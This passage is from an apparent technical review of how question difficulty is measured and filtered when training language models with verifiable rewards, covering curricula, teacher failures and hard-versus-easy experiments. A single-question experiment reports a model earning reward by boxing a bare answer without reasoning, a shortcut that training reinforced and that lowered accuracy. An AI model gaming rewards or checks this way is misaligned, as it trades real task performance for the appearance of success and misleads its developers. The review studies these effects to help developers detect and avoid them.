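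Repeated measurements can agree well even when the token limit causes many of the failures. Chakma and colleagues also tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a limit of 1,024 tokens. 79% of its rollouts contained no readable answer, and two-thirds of the questions counted as hard. Two measurements agreed at 0.68, close to the 0.70 for the smaller model with the same number of rollouts, because the limit cut off responses to much the same questions each time. Chakma and colleagues rightly excluded this result from their evidence. Fewer than 10% of the smaller model's responses were truncated, which helps explain why a longer limit hardly changed its list of hard questions.

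Answer formats can also distort comparisons between models. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) found that on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, a program could not extract an answer from 12.4% of a small model's responses and 5.4% of a larger model's. Most of these responses were truncated. The paper recommends a length limit that truncates fewer than 5% of responses. Checking that rate takes little compute, so it makes sense to do it before generating hundreds more rollouts.

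### When the policy changes

A label that is accurate when assigned can be wrong a few hundred training steps later. In *Learning Like Humans*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2025) ordered questions from easy to hard by the starting model's accuracy. At several points in training, they had the current model attempt the next 300 questions and ranked them again. The new ranks differed more from the original ones as training went on. Part of this may be noise, since late batches contain the hardest questions, many of which have nearly equal pass rates. Zhang and colleagues re-measure only the next batch, which takes much less compute than re-measuring the whole pool.

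In *Act Only When It Pays*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) followed questions over repeated passes through the training data. More than 90% of the questions that gave a uniform group (all correct or all failed) in one pass had also done so in some earlier pass. However, about 20% of the questions with a uniform group in the past later gave a mixed one. Because these figures combine both kinds of uniform group, they do not show how often unsolved questions become solvable. A question can also go from a failed group to a mixed one without any change in the policy, since at a steady 5% pass rate a group of eight is mixed 34% of the time. Removing a question permanently after one failed group is therefore a mistake. Zheng and colleagues instead lower a question's chance of being sampled after each consecutive uniform group, but never to zero.

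Pooling five past groups of eight attempts at a question gives 40 attempts and a smaller sampling error, but the resulting estimate is an average over five different policies. *CurES* (2025) accumulates results for a fixed number of steps and then restarts the estimates.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Train at the Moving Edge*, use past results to make a first selection and then check it against the current policy without generating any answers. They run each candidate question through the policy, measure its average uncertainty about the next token of the question text, and keep the half with the highest uncertainty. The check takes 0.82 seconds, less than 0.4% of a training step. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the whole method reached about the same accuracy as dynamic sampling but needed 3.1 million rollouts instead of 7.6 million. Replacing the uncertainty measure with question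 length or other surface features lowered average accuracy by about four to five points. This supports using the measure to choose useful questions, but the measure does not test whether the policy can solve any particular one.

### Cheaper predictors

Other methods try to estimate difficulty without many rollouts by the policy. The simplest is to ask another model. *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning* (2025) used GPT-4o to rate mathematics problems from 1 to 5. A curriculum based on these ratings beat training without a curriculum, but one based on measured pass rates did better.

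One reason may be that difficulty for people and difficulty for a model are different things. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained simple predictors on models' internal activations before they began to answer. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with difficulty for human test-takers, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the models' own success rates. (A rank correlation of 1 means identical order, and 0 means no relation.)

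Predictors can still save a lot of computing. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026) uses a small model that learns from results across questions, and reports performance comparable to dynamic sampling while using 31% to 34% as many rollouts. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (Jiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) scores questions from the opening part of a single response. This also avoids relying on attempts at a complete response, 26% to 32% of which did not finish within their length limit.

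*ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) tested how well a smaller model's pass rates predict those of the model to be trained. It compared a 3-billion-parameter model, which made 16 attempts at each of 250 questions, with the 7-billion-parameter policy chosen for training. The rank correlation between their pass rates was 0.62 over the whole pool, but 0.38 among the 76 questions most likely to give mixed groups, those with pass rates of roughly 18% to 82%. Some drop is normal when the range of pass rates narrows, but the small model was also plainly wrong about 21 of these 76 useful questions, which it either always or never solved. The length of a model's reasoning was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.27 over the pool.

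Sha and colleagues treat the small model's results as weak evidence, worth about four attempts by the policy, and update them with the policy's own results. They give each pass rate a range of possible values and compute the chance of a mixed group over that range. If every pass rate is equally likely at the start, the chance that the next eight rollouts will be mixed is still 47% after eight failures and 11% after 64. Those figures are too high for a pool with many impossible questions, but the method doesn't assume that a question with no recorded successes has a pass rate of zero.

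Starting from the small model's results cut the number of uniform groups in the first ten steps by 55%, with no clear change in final accuracy. Combined with dynamic sampling, it reduced policy rollouts by about 875 per run, but the small model first had to generate 4,000 rollouts. If both models used the same compute per rollout, it would take about five runs to make up for those 4,000, though a smaller model should use less. A wrongly low initial score can also take longer to correct, because the policy attempts only the questions that the method selects. In the run that Sha and colleagues traced, the policy had tried 69 of the 76 useful questions by step 30.

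## How are training sets assembled from questions that the model or its teacher fails?

Developers usually clean a large pool of questions and then filter it by difficulty. They remove questions that are too easy, typically those that a weak model or the policy already solves. They also remove questions that a strong model never solves, assuming these are defective or too hard to learn from. Many developers then spread the remaining questions over several training stages and measure their difficulty again as the policy improves.

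### From 11.4 million questions to 460,000

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) began by merging the top-ranked mathematics datasets on OpenDataArena, a platform they run that ranks training datasets by how much they improve a model. Their paper, *Closing the Data Loop*, reports the size of the pool after each step.

| Step | Questions left | Share of the original pool |
|---|---|---|
| Merge the datasets | 11.4 million | 100% |
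| Remove duplicates and questions that overlap with benchmarks | 4.3 million | 37.7% |
| Remove unsuitable questions | 3.3 million | 28.9% |
| Lower filter | 815,300 | 7.2% |
| Upper filter | 459,600 | 4.0% |

Some of the unsuitable questions were not mathematics, and others lacked a premise, a figure or a definition. Gao and colleagues also removed proofs, which are hard to mark automatically, and multiple-choice and true/false questions, which a model can guess. A language model then extracted a short final answer from each published solution to serve as the reference answer.

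The lower filter dropped every question that the small model Qwen3-8B answered correctly at least once in four attempts without extended reasoning. This removed three quarters of the pool. For the upper filter, a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, made five attempts at each remaining question with extended reasoning. The filter dropped the question if none of the five answers matched the reference answer. This removed 355,700 questions, or 44% of those that the small model had failed.

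Suppose the pool contains two copies of the bag question, one with the correct answer key of 1/3 and one with a wrong key of 1/2. Qwen3-8B answers 1/3 every time, so the lower filter drops the correct copy and keeps the defective one. A filter that keeps only failures never drops a question whose key no model matches. If 1% of the 3.3 million questions had such keys, they would make up 4% of the pool after the lower filter. The upper filter removes the defective copy because the larger model also answers 1/3. But it also removes sound questions that are too hard for the larger model, and some that the larger model fails only by chance.

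Gao and colleagues built this set for supervised fine-tuning, in which a student model learns to reproduce worked solutions. Another model, AM-Thinking-v1, wrote the solutions, so the student could learn from a question it had never solved. In RLVR the student has to find the solution itself, so questions it has just failed all four times would often give no update.

Their evidence for choosing failed questions therefore applies mainly to supervised training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 100,000 questions chosen in different ways. Prioritizing questions that Qwen3-8B failed in all four attempts gave an average score of 44.7% on four benchmarks, compared with 37.2% for random selection. More than half of the gain came from the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and the score on AIME 2025 fell slightly.

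### Choosing the model that filters

Recipes for reinforcement learning usually filter out easy questions less strictly, so questions that the policy sometimes solves stay in. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's report on an open-weight model, drops only questions that the starting model solves every time. *P1-VL* (2026), which describes a model for physics olympiad problems with diagrams, drops questions that a 30-billion-parameter model solves in more than 70% of 72 attempts.

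The upper filter varies more because either the policy or a stronger model can apply it. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) uses a weak model to remove easy questions, then drops every question that the model to be trained never solves. The remaining questions are likely to give mixed groups from the start, but the set contains no harder ones for when the policy improves.

Excluding tasks that a model always solves or always fails removes an especially large share of the available tasks for coding agents. *SWE-Master* (2026) made between 3 and 12 attempts at each task in open software-engineering datasets and excluded most of the tasks for this reason. With so few attempts, the model must have failed some of them every time by chance.

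Failed questions also take the most computing power to screen. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026), which trains a model to use tools, keeps questions that the model solves in one to six of eight attempts. It stops testing a question once the result is clear. Three attempts can be enough, because one success and two failures put a question within the limits, but a question the model cannot solve takes all eight. Attempts at web-search questions are slower still, so the developers first ask a strong model to answer these without searching and drop the ones it can often answer from memory. This filter removes easy questions with little computation but cannot identify impossible ones.

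Reusing published pass rates also saves computing power. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) takes the pass rates of a 32-billion-parameter model, published with the Skywork-OR1 training data, and keeps the 6,702 mathematics problems on which that model did badly. However, these pass rates describe a different model from the one being trained. Selecting by difficulty can also change the mix of topics. In one collection, *Structure Over Scale* found that a difficulty cutoff raised the share of abstract topics such as manifolds and field theory and reduced the share of routine calculus.

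### Saving hard questions for later

A question that the policy never solves today may give mixed groups after a few hundred steps, so several recipes hold such questions back.

Within each subject, *Nemotron 3 Nano* draws questions according to a bell curve over pass rates, and gradually moves the centre of the curve from easy questions to hard ones during training. Questions that the starting model rarely solved therefore appear mostly near the end.

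*GLM-4.5* (2025), the report on an open-weight model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a sharper switch, from moderately difficult questions to very hard ones. The second stage takes questions only from a pool with verified answers, and uses only those with no success in 8 attempts but at least one in 512. In an experiment with a smaller model, the score on AIME 2024 kept rising after the switch, while the score of a run that continued with moderate questions levelled off.

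A question with a 1% pass rate meets both conditions about 92% of the time. The figure falls to about 6% at a pass rate of 30%, because the model usually succeeds within eight attempts, and to about 40% at a pass rate of 0.1%, because 512 attempts are often too few. The search takes a lot of compute because a question that the model cannot solve uses all 512 attempts, so 10,000 such questions would take 5.1 million rollouts.

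Verified answers are important here because a question with a wrong key can meet the same conditions. Suppose the key to the bag question wrongly gives 1/2, and the model makes the same mistake in 1% of its attempts. The question then has the same 92% chance of entering the second stage, where GRPO would strongly reinforce the rare mistake.

In *Aryabhata 2*, Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a 20-billion-parameter model at the education company PhysicsWallah for Indian entrance examinations. The starting model attempted each question four times, and the researchers decided when to use the question based on how many attempts succeeded.

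| Phase | Successes in four attempts | Questions | Rollouts per question | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | about 5,000 | 8 | 300 |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | about 80,000 | 8, rising to 16 | about 5,000 |
| 3 | 0 | about 15,000 | 64, rising to 128 | about 700 |

The easy questions serve only to teach the answer format. The large groups in the last phase suit questions with very low pass rates. At a pass rate of 1%, a group of 128 has a 72% chance of containing both correct and incorrect answers, so the policy is likely to learn something from such a question even if it sees it only once. This matters because the policy may not see each question many times in a phase of only 700 steps. Four attempts are a rough screen, however, so some of the 15,000 questions were probably only moderately hard.

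*DRIVE*, a coding recipe from Tencent (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2025), gradually narrows the training set to the hardest problems. A 32-billion-parameter model first trained on about 9,000 competitive-programming problems, with eight rollouts each. It then trained on the hardest problems from a set of 175 with thorough tests: the 72 hardest for 64 steps, the 50 hardest for 32 steps and the 25 hardest for another 32. The paper reports 64 rollouts per problem for this second stage in one place and 80 in another.

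The success rate on 33 recent problems from the Codeforces programming contests rose from 11.5% before reinforcement learning to 18.2% after it. A model trained only on the 9,000 problems reached 10.2%. When Zhu, Cai and colleagues skipped the broad first stage and trained only on the hard problems, the model reached 14.2% on Codeforces but did worse on easier contest problems from LeetCode. This suggests that the hard problems helped most after broader training. However, the test set is so small that the 6.7-point increase amounts to about two problems.

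*DRIVE* also compares its recipe with training on all 175 problems, which did much worse. Zhu, Cai and colleagues conclude that easy problems dilute the reward signal. But that run also skipped the first stage and used that stage's shorter length limit, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of difficulty. A recipe like this depends heavily on good tests, because with only 25 problems left in the final phase, a single defective one would take up 4% of the rollouts.

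### Letting dropped questions return

A staged plan relies on measurements that go out of date, so some developers change the set during training. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) do this for two Nvidia models in *Nemotron-Cascade*. After each pass through the mathematics questions, they drop those on which every rollout succeeded or every rollout failed. A failed question has a 10% chance of returning, because the policy may since have learned to solve it, and a solved one has a 1% chance, in case the policy has forgotten how. About 90% of the training samples then contribute to the update, and the method needs fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling.

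A 10% chance of returning is low for a dropped question, because one group of eight failed attempts proves little. If Nvidia repeats the draw after every pass through the pool, a dropped question waits ten passes on average. A run of 500 steps, with 128 questions per step, goes through a pool of 14,000 questions fewer than five times. The passes get shorter as the pool shrinks, but many questions dropped early probably never return.

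Testing the questions again is more reliable than drawing them at random. When progress stalls, *Nemotron 3 Nano* has the best model so far attempt the questions again and builds a new curriculum from the results. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* first trains on only part of its filtered questions, then filters the rest with intermediate versions of the policy. Both methods let a better model attempt questions that the starting model failed, but they require more rollouts.

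*HEAPA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of updating with new questions. The method, developed at Amazon, scores each question by the average reward of its rollouts and splits the pool into a harder and an easier part. Each batch comes mainly from the boundary between the two, so a question that the policy never solves stays at the far end of the hard part and is seldom chosen. After training on a question, the method moves it to an archive and can bring it back later.

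The policy also writes variations on the questions it trains on, and a teacher supplies their answers. Good results on the variations raise the original question's score. If the variations are of equal difficulty, the new score is halfway between the old score and the variations' average. An original with a score of 0 whose variations average 0.6 would move to 0.3, so the method can detect progress on an archived question without the policy attempting it again. The method discards variations that the teacher marks as unsolvable. For the rest, the teacher's answer is the only reference, so any mistake it makes becomes an error in the answer key.

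### When the teacher fails too

When even the teacher fails a question, a developer can drop it, set it aside until a better model is available, check it for defects, or help the teacher solve it.

The simplest way to handle a question that even the teacher fails is to drop it. *Ring-lite* (2025), which describes a small open reasoning model from Inclusion AI, discards questions that neither its own starting model nor DeepSeek-R1 can solve. The stated aim is to keep only questions that contribute to the policy's updates. The rule only partly achieves this because a question that DeepSeek-R1 solves but the policy does not will produce no update until the policy finds a correct answer. The case for dropping questions is stronger in *RelayLLM* (2026), where a small model learns to call a large one for help while answering, because calling the large model doesn't help on questions it consistently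 fails.

Dropping the questions that the teacher fails leaves a training set with nothing beyond the teacher's ability. This limits supervised training fairly directly, because the student sees only solutions that the teacher managed to write. The limit is looser in RLVR, because a question stays in the set if the teacher solves it even occasionally, and the policy can then learn to solve it reliably. The larger of the two models in *Nemotron-Cascade* scored 77.5% on LiveCodeBench v5, a programming benchmark, while DeepSeek-R1-0528, the teacher that had written its worked solutions, scored 74.8%. In mathematics, the student stayed behind the teacher, with 89.7% against 91.4% on AIME 2024.

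Programming problems offer a way around the limit, because human solutions can show that a problem is solvable. *Ring-lite* kept a programming problem only if at least one accepted solution from the original contest site passed all its tests. This filter removes problems whose tests nobody can pass, but it doesn't check whether a model can solve the rest.

A question that the teacher fails can be deferred and tried again with a stronger model. *Magistral* (2025), on the first reasoning model from the French company Mistral, started with 699,000 mathematics questions and kept 501,000 after cleaning. An existing model, Mistral Large 2, attempted each question 16 times. The developers removed the questions it never solved or solved too often, and used the rest to train a 24-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning. They used this model only to grade the questions' difficulty more accurately.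 It attempted the entire original pool, including the questions Mistral Large 2 had never solved, 16 times per question, and the developers removed the easiest and those still unsolved. After a further check on the answer keys, 38,000 remained.

The developers considered the second round crucial because Mistral Large 2 alone would probably have discarded many hard but sound questions as unsolvable. They report only the final count, so it is unclear how many of these questions the second round recovered. One round of grading takes about 8 million responses, 16 for each of 501,000 questions, and the new grader itself required a full training run. Mistral obtained a stronger teacher without relying on another company's model, but questions too hard for the new grader were still discarded.

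### How many successes are enough?

The rule for deciding whether a teacher has solved a question can matter as much as the choice of teacher. Rastogi and colleagues accept a question if any attempt by GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model than the one they train, matches the answer key. One attempt was enough for about 80% of questions. The model got four more attempts at the rest and then, if necessary, another sixteen. They dropped about 110,000 questions for which no attempt matched.

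Wang, Lee and colleagues used a much stricter rule for their mathematics questions because one of their sources contained scanning and parsing errors. DeepSeek-R1 made up to eight attempts at each question, and they kept the question only if the majority answer was correct. The table shows how often each rule would keep a question that the solver gets right 10% or 50% of the time. It assumes independent attempts, defines a majority as at least five of eight, and leaves out each recipe's other filters.

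| Recipe | Rule | Kept if solved 10% of the time | Kept if solved 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Any of 5 attempts | 41% | 97% |
| *Magistral* | Any of 16 attempts | 81% | over 99.9% |
| Rastogi and colleagues | Any of 21 attempts | 89% | over 99.9% |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | Majority of 8 attempts | under 0.1% | 36% |

The same percentages apply to wrong answer keys. If the key wrongly gives 1/2 for the bag question and the solver makes the same mistake 10% of the time, the rule used by Rastogi and colleagues keeps the question 89% of the time, and the majority rule almost never does. A lenient rule therefore keeps questions with wrong keys as readily as it keeps hard questions. The risk is greatest for multiple-choice questions, which Rastogi and colleagues include, because they have only a few wrong options and a mistaken solver may easily pick the one in the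 key.

*Magistral* adds a check that partly avoids this trade-off. After grading, its developers removed questions on which most of the 16 attempts agreed on an answer that differed from the key. If twelve attempts at the bag question end in 1/3 and two end in the key's 1/2, the question passes the "any of 16" rule, but the majority check removes it. The check keeps a hard question when the attempts give many different wrong answers. But it can also remove a sound question with a tempting trap, because most attempts make the same mistake.

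### Auditing and repairing questions

Developers can also audit the question itself, rather than infer a defect from models' answers as each of these rules does. *P1-VL* treated a question that its 30-billion-parameter model failed in all 72 attempts as either very hard or malformed. It used a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, to check whether the text matched the diagram and whether any physical quantity or numerical value was missing, and then to rewrite ambiguous descriptions. The auditing model does not have to solve the problem, so this approach can save a question that no available teacher can solve.

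An audit limited to questions with no successes is small enough to be practical, but it misses defective questions where the model's answer sometimes matches an incorrect key. Repairs can also introduce errors. If the bag question is missing the number of blue balls, an auditor might fill in 12 when the original had 24. The question would then look complete, but the original key of 1/3 would be wrong.

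*Magistral* used the majority output of known solutions to repair programming tests. It ran the known solutions to each problem on all the tests and discarded tests on which the solutions disagreed too much. Where the solutions agreed with each other but none matched the expected output, it replaced that output with the most common one. This works only if enough of the known solutions are correct. Human checking is the most expensive kind of audit. *Ring-lite* had experts work out answers and models of several sizes solve each problem, then excluded problems that failed these checks.

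### Helping the teacher succeed

If a question is sound but the policy fails it, the teacher can provide a hint, as in Zhu and Han's method. If the teacher also fails, it needs help first. *PROOF-Gen* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026) describes Apple's method for helping the teacher, which is designed for models that use software tools.

Their main test used simulated customer-service tasks from the telecom part of the benchmark τ²-bench. The teacher, GPT-4o, solved only 158 of 2,171 training tasks. In two thirds of GPT-4o's failed attempts on a wider set of τ²-bench tasks, more than half of the tool calls were correct, but one missed action made the attempt fail. Retrying may not help if the teacher keeps going wrong at the same decision.

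For each failed task, a stronger model, GPT-5.1, reads the record of the attempt and the verifier's feedback. It writes a "cheatsheet" for that task, with advice such as the order in which to run diagnostic tools. GPT-4o starts the task again with the cheatsheet in its instructions. If GPT-4o fails again, GPT-5.1 revises the advice, for up to ten rounds. Once GPT-4o succeeds, Ta and colleagues delete the cheatsheet and add the successful attempt to the student's training data.

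They tried this on 300 of the failed telecom tasks and recovered 279, or 93%. Fifteen of those succeeded only because the simulation ran again, and they attribute the other 264 to the cheatsheets. On BFCL, another tool-use benchmark, GPT-4o had already solved more than half of the tasks, and the remaining ones were harder. The method recovered 89 of 264 failures there, even with the newer GPT-5.4 writing the advice. They dropped the other 175.

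Most of the improvement came from the stronger model. On a separate set of 82 failures, advice from GPT-5.1 led to a success in 98% of cases, compared with 24% when GPT-4o wrote its own advice. GPT-5.1 could also solve 83% of the 300 telecom tasks by itself. The method is therefore limited by the stronger model's ability instead of the teacher's. Ta and colleagues still prefer to have GPT-4o carry out the tasks, because this takes fewer calls to the expensive model and the student keeps GPT-4o's shorter reply style.

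A 4-billion-parameter student trained on both the original successes and the recovered ones solved 52.9% of the telecom test tasks, up from 13.2%. Training on the original successes alone did not increase the number of tasks it completed. The combined set had 437 examples instead of 158, so its size may explain part of the difference. The training and test tasks could also come from the same templates.

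This was supervised training, where the student can learn directly from a single recovered solution. In RLVR, a recovered solution would show that the task can be completed under its tests, but the policy would still have to succeed without the cheatsheet before it could learn anything. The solution also would not show that the tests are right. The model that writes the cheatsheet is given the failed checks, so if a test is faulty, the cheatsheet may lead the teacher to a wrong solution that passes.

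## Does training on harder questions make better models?

In some experiments, a model learns most from the questions it fails most often, while in others, training on the hardest questions doesn't help or makes the model worse. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from teams defining "hard" differently.

### Evidence for hard questions

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, asked which tenth of a question pool a developer should train on. They had the starting model attempt each question several times, then formed four training sets: the tenth with the lowest pass rates, the tenth with the highest, a tenth around the median and a random tenth. Their main pool was the 7,473 grade-school word problems in GSM8K's training set, and the model attempted each one five times. Every run lasted 1,000 GRPO steps, with one question and eight rollouts per step. The table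 gives the gain in test accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Easiest tenth | Around the median | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |

Training on the hardest tenth of the questions worked best for every model. For three of the four models it beat the easiest tenth by a wide margin, but its lead over a random tenth was only 1 to 5 points. The largest gain in the results is about 40 points, although the abstract mentions gains of "up to 47%".

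In a second pool, the model had to track seven objects as they changed places. Training on the hardest tenth beat training on a random tenth by 15 points for Qwen3-4B, 10 for Qwen3-14B and 4 for Phi-4. However, a tenth of that pool is only 12 questions, so each run repeated them about 80 times.

Pikus and colleagues explain the gains by how often a group was mixed. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, 34% of groups from the hardest tenth of questions were mixed, compared with 19% from the random tenth and 4% from the easiest. Across models and question sets, the share of mixed groups accounted for about two thirds of the variation in gains.

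The same count shows that the median set was a poor test of training on medium-difficulty questions. On GSM8K, only 19% to 25% of its groups contained both right and wrong answers for the Qwen and Phi models, and 42% did for Llama. At a 50% pass rate, nearly every group of eight would. The models must have been solving many of the median questions every time for much of the run. The hardest tenth may have done best because it was the set on which the models still made mistakes.

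Qwen3-14B gained 39.4 points, so it began at 61% or below, which is low for a model of that size on grade-school arithmetic. It could probably solve some of the "hard" questions already, but did not finish its answers or format them as the verifier required. Training can fix such failures quickly.

Another comparison split the questions at a pass rate of 25%, so the harder group contained those answered correctly at most once in five attempts. Qwen3-4B reached 84% on GSM8K after training on the 409 harder questions, 70% after training on the 591 easier ones and 77% after training on all 1,000. The order was the same for Phi-4. Qwen3-8B scored 86% with the harder questions and 85% with all the questions, so adding the easier ones made almost no difference. On the object-tracking puzzle, it did slightly better with the easier questions. The comparison also doesn't show whether a 10% pass rate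 is better than a 50% one, because pass rates in the easier group run from 25% to 100%.

There is very little evidence that training on hard questions helps models solve more difficult mathematics. Qwen3-4B solved five of the 15 problems on one AIME 2025 exam (33.3%) within eight attempts at each, and six (40.0%) after training on the hardest tenth of GSM8K.

### Evidence against the hardest questions

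*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports nearly the opposite result on competition problems. The researchers had each starting model attempt the questions in MATH, grouped the questions by number of successes, and trained the model on each group with the same rollout budget. The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math.

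| Training questions | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.9 | 36.1 |
| All | 37.6 | 46.7 |
| Solved in 8 of 8 attempts | 33.6 | 43.0 |
| Solved in some of 8 attempts | 38.1 | 47.6 |
| Solved in 1 of 1 attempt | 35.7 | 42.8 |
| Failed in 1 of 1 attempt | 34.0 | 42.0 |
| Failed in 2 of 2 attempts | 33.3 | 39.2 |
| Failed in 4 of 4 attempts | 32.6 | 37.7 |
| Failed in 8 of 8 attempts | 31.9 | 35.4 |

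Training on the questions with no success in eight attempts was close to useless. It left the smaller model one point above its starting score and the larger one slightly below. Training on the easy and medium groups together gave the best results, better than training on all the questions.

It is less certain that the medium group trains better models than the full set than that the hardest questions train poorly. Training on the medium group alone beat training on the full set by 0.5 points for the smaller model and 1.0 for the larger, but a single AIME problem moves the five-benchmark average by 0.67 points. The paper also gives the smaller model's full-data average as 37.6 in one place and 36.7 in another. The safest reading is that dropping never-solved questions does not hurt performance. A third model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, did not improve on its starting average with any group,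 so its results are little evidence either way.

In the last four rows of the table, the score falls at every step for both models as the number of consecutive failures rises from one to eight. Questions that the 7B model had failed once were almost as good for training as questions it had solved once. Both groups contain many questions with middling pass rates, because a single attempt is weak evidence of how often the model can solve a question. Requiring eight consecutive failures removes most of those questions and leaves mainly ones the model can hardly ever solve.

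Wu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Progressive Mastery*, found a larger drop in scores from keeping hard questions. They ranked 9,255 MATH questions by how often the model solved them in 16 attempts, then trained in three stages, with the hardest third last. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 26.4 when the hard questions were kept and 37.5 when they were discarded. The 7B model averaged 41.3 with them and 44.9 without them.

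The 11-point difference for the smaller model may be misleading. After ordinary GRPO, the model scored only 51.8% on MATH-500, a 500-problem test, while *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty* reports 65.0% for the same model before any training and 70.0% after GRPO on all of MATH. The prompts and settings differ, but the training that included hard questions may have gone wrong in some way that discarding them avoided. The reward also included a point for correct formatting, so a final stage full of questions the model always fails may have mostly trained it to format its answers.

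In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) compared training on all five levels of MATH, whose problems people graded by difficulty, with training on only levels 1 to 3. Leaving out the two hardest levels raised overall accuracy from 18.7% to 21.5% for a 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 36.6% to 38.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter one. A 3-billion-parameter model scored about 47% either way. The 1.5-billion-parameter model also scored higher on level 5 problems when it had trained on none of them (14.9% against 12.5%).

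The easier set required only about 45% of the training steps, so Yadav and colleagues checked whether shorter training explained the gain. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on a random sample of all levels, the same size as the easier set, and it did worse than when trained on the full set. Difficulty is therefore a more likely explanation than shorter training.

Their reward may have made hard questions less useful for training. A wrong answer at level 5 scored −2.3, while an answer the program could not read scored −6. In a group with three wrong answers and one unreadable one, GRPO gives each wrong answer an advantage of about +0.58 and so reinforces it for being readable. Unreadable answers were common on level 5 problems, at 18% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so hard questions could keep producing updates unrelated to solving them. The reward also gave correct answers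 more credit at higher levels, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels most of the extra within a group.

Yadav and colleagues also found that the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored higher on MATH problems with numerical answers after training on GSM8K (44.6%) than after training on MATH (about 39%). The GSM8K run used a learning rate three times as high and two passes through the data instead of one, so GSM8K's easier questions are only one possible reason for the higher score.

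### Training on a single question

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tested the effect of individual questions by training the 1.5-billion-parameter model on one question at a time, in thirty runs, ten for each level of difficulty. The table gives the average score over the five benchmarks. The starting model averaged 31.1 in this experiment.

| Question's record in 8 attempts | Mean of ten runs | Worst run | Best run |
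|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 35.1 | 33.4 | 36.2 |
| Sometimes solved | 35.5 | 33.9 | 37.6 |
| Never solved | 32.6 | 26.0 | 39.8 |

Every easy or medium question improved the model, but the effects of the ten hard questions varied much more. On three of them, the model never earned a reward and hardly changed. On the other seven, it learned to earn the reward at least 98% of the time. Four of those seven runs raised the MATH-500 score from its initial 64.0%, and three lowered it, in one case to 48.0%.

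The best of the thirty runs used a question from the never-solved group, but the model was already earning the reward on 43% of its rollouts for that question when training began. At that pass rate, the model would fail eight times in a row about 1% of the time. The question was therefore probably of medium difficulty and mislabeled as hard.

In the harmful runs, rewards reinforced a bad habit. One question asked for an angle in a geometric figure, and the answer was 40. The model sometimes earned the reward by writing 40 in the box with no reasoning, and GRPO strongly reinforced this rare success. The habit of answering immediately carries over to every other question. Over 58 steps, the average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 65.0% to 48.4%. Responses shortened well before scores dropped, so developers could monitor response length as an early warning.

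Some of the harmful questions also had wrong answer keys. In one, Henry takes nine pills a day for 14 days. Four of the daily pills cost $1.50 each and the other five cost $7 each. The total is $574, but the key gives $41, the cost for one day. The model earns the reward only if it leaves out the multiplication by 14, which it will do less often as its reasoning improves.

Training on one question exaggerates these effects. In an ordinary batch of 128 questions, many of the others would penalize a bare guess, so a single bad question would have little influence. The experiment shows that a rare reward can have these effects when no other questions counteract it, but not how often it does in normal training.

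The researchers also examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Training on never-solved questions weakened more of the features associated with reasoning than training on easier ones did. The interpretation of individual features is less reliable. The researchers treat features tied to words such as "implies" and "conclude" as signs of advanced reasoning gained from hard questions, but elsewhere they treat features tied to "therefore" and "so" as filler that hard questions encourage.

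### Questions that earn rewards but barely improve

A model can also earn genuine rewards on a hard question during training yet make little progress on it. Chen and colleagues call such questions unlearnable if the model still solved them less than 10% of the time at the end of each of the three runs.

| Model | Unlearnable | Learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30.2% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.9% | 31.6% |
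| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 14.2% |

The percentages are shares of all the questions that the starting model solved less than 10% of the time. Most of the remaining questions produced no reward in at least one run. Roughly half of the hard questions that produced rewards were unlearnable.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the unlearnable questions lag because they produce too few correct rollouts. They sampled 32 rollouts for every question in a batch and kept one correct and seven incorrect, reusing a correct rollout from an earlier step when the current policy had found none. The learnable questions improved more slowly than before but still pulled ahead of the unlearnable ones. Groups of 64 rollouts did not close the gap, nor did supervised training on correct solutions from another model.

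GRPO's limits on updates do not seem to explain why the model failed to learn from these rollouts. The algorithm normally limits how far one update can change a token's probability and penalizes drift from the starting model. Both limits would matter most if the correct answers were very improbable to begin with. But the correct rollouts on unlearnable questions were about as probable as those on other questions, and the limit on token changes applied to them about as often. Loosening that limit or removing the drift penalty made no difference.

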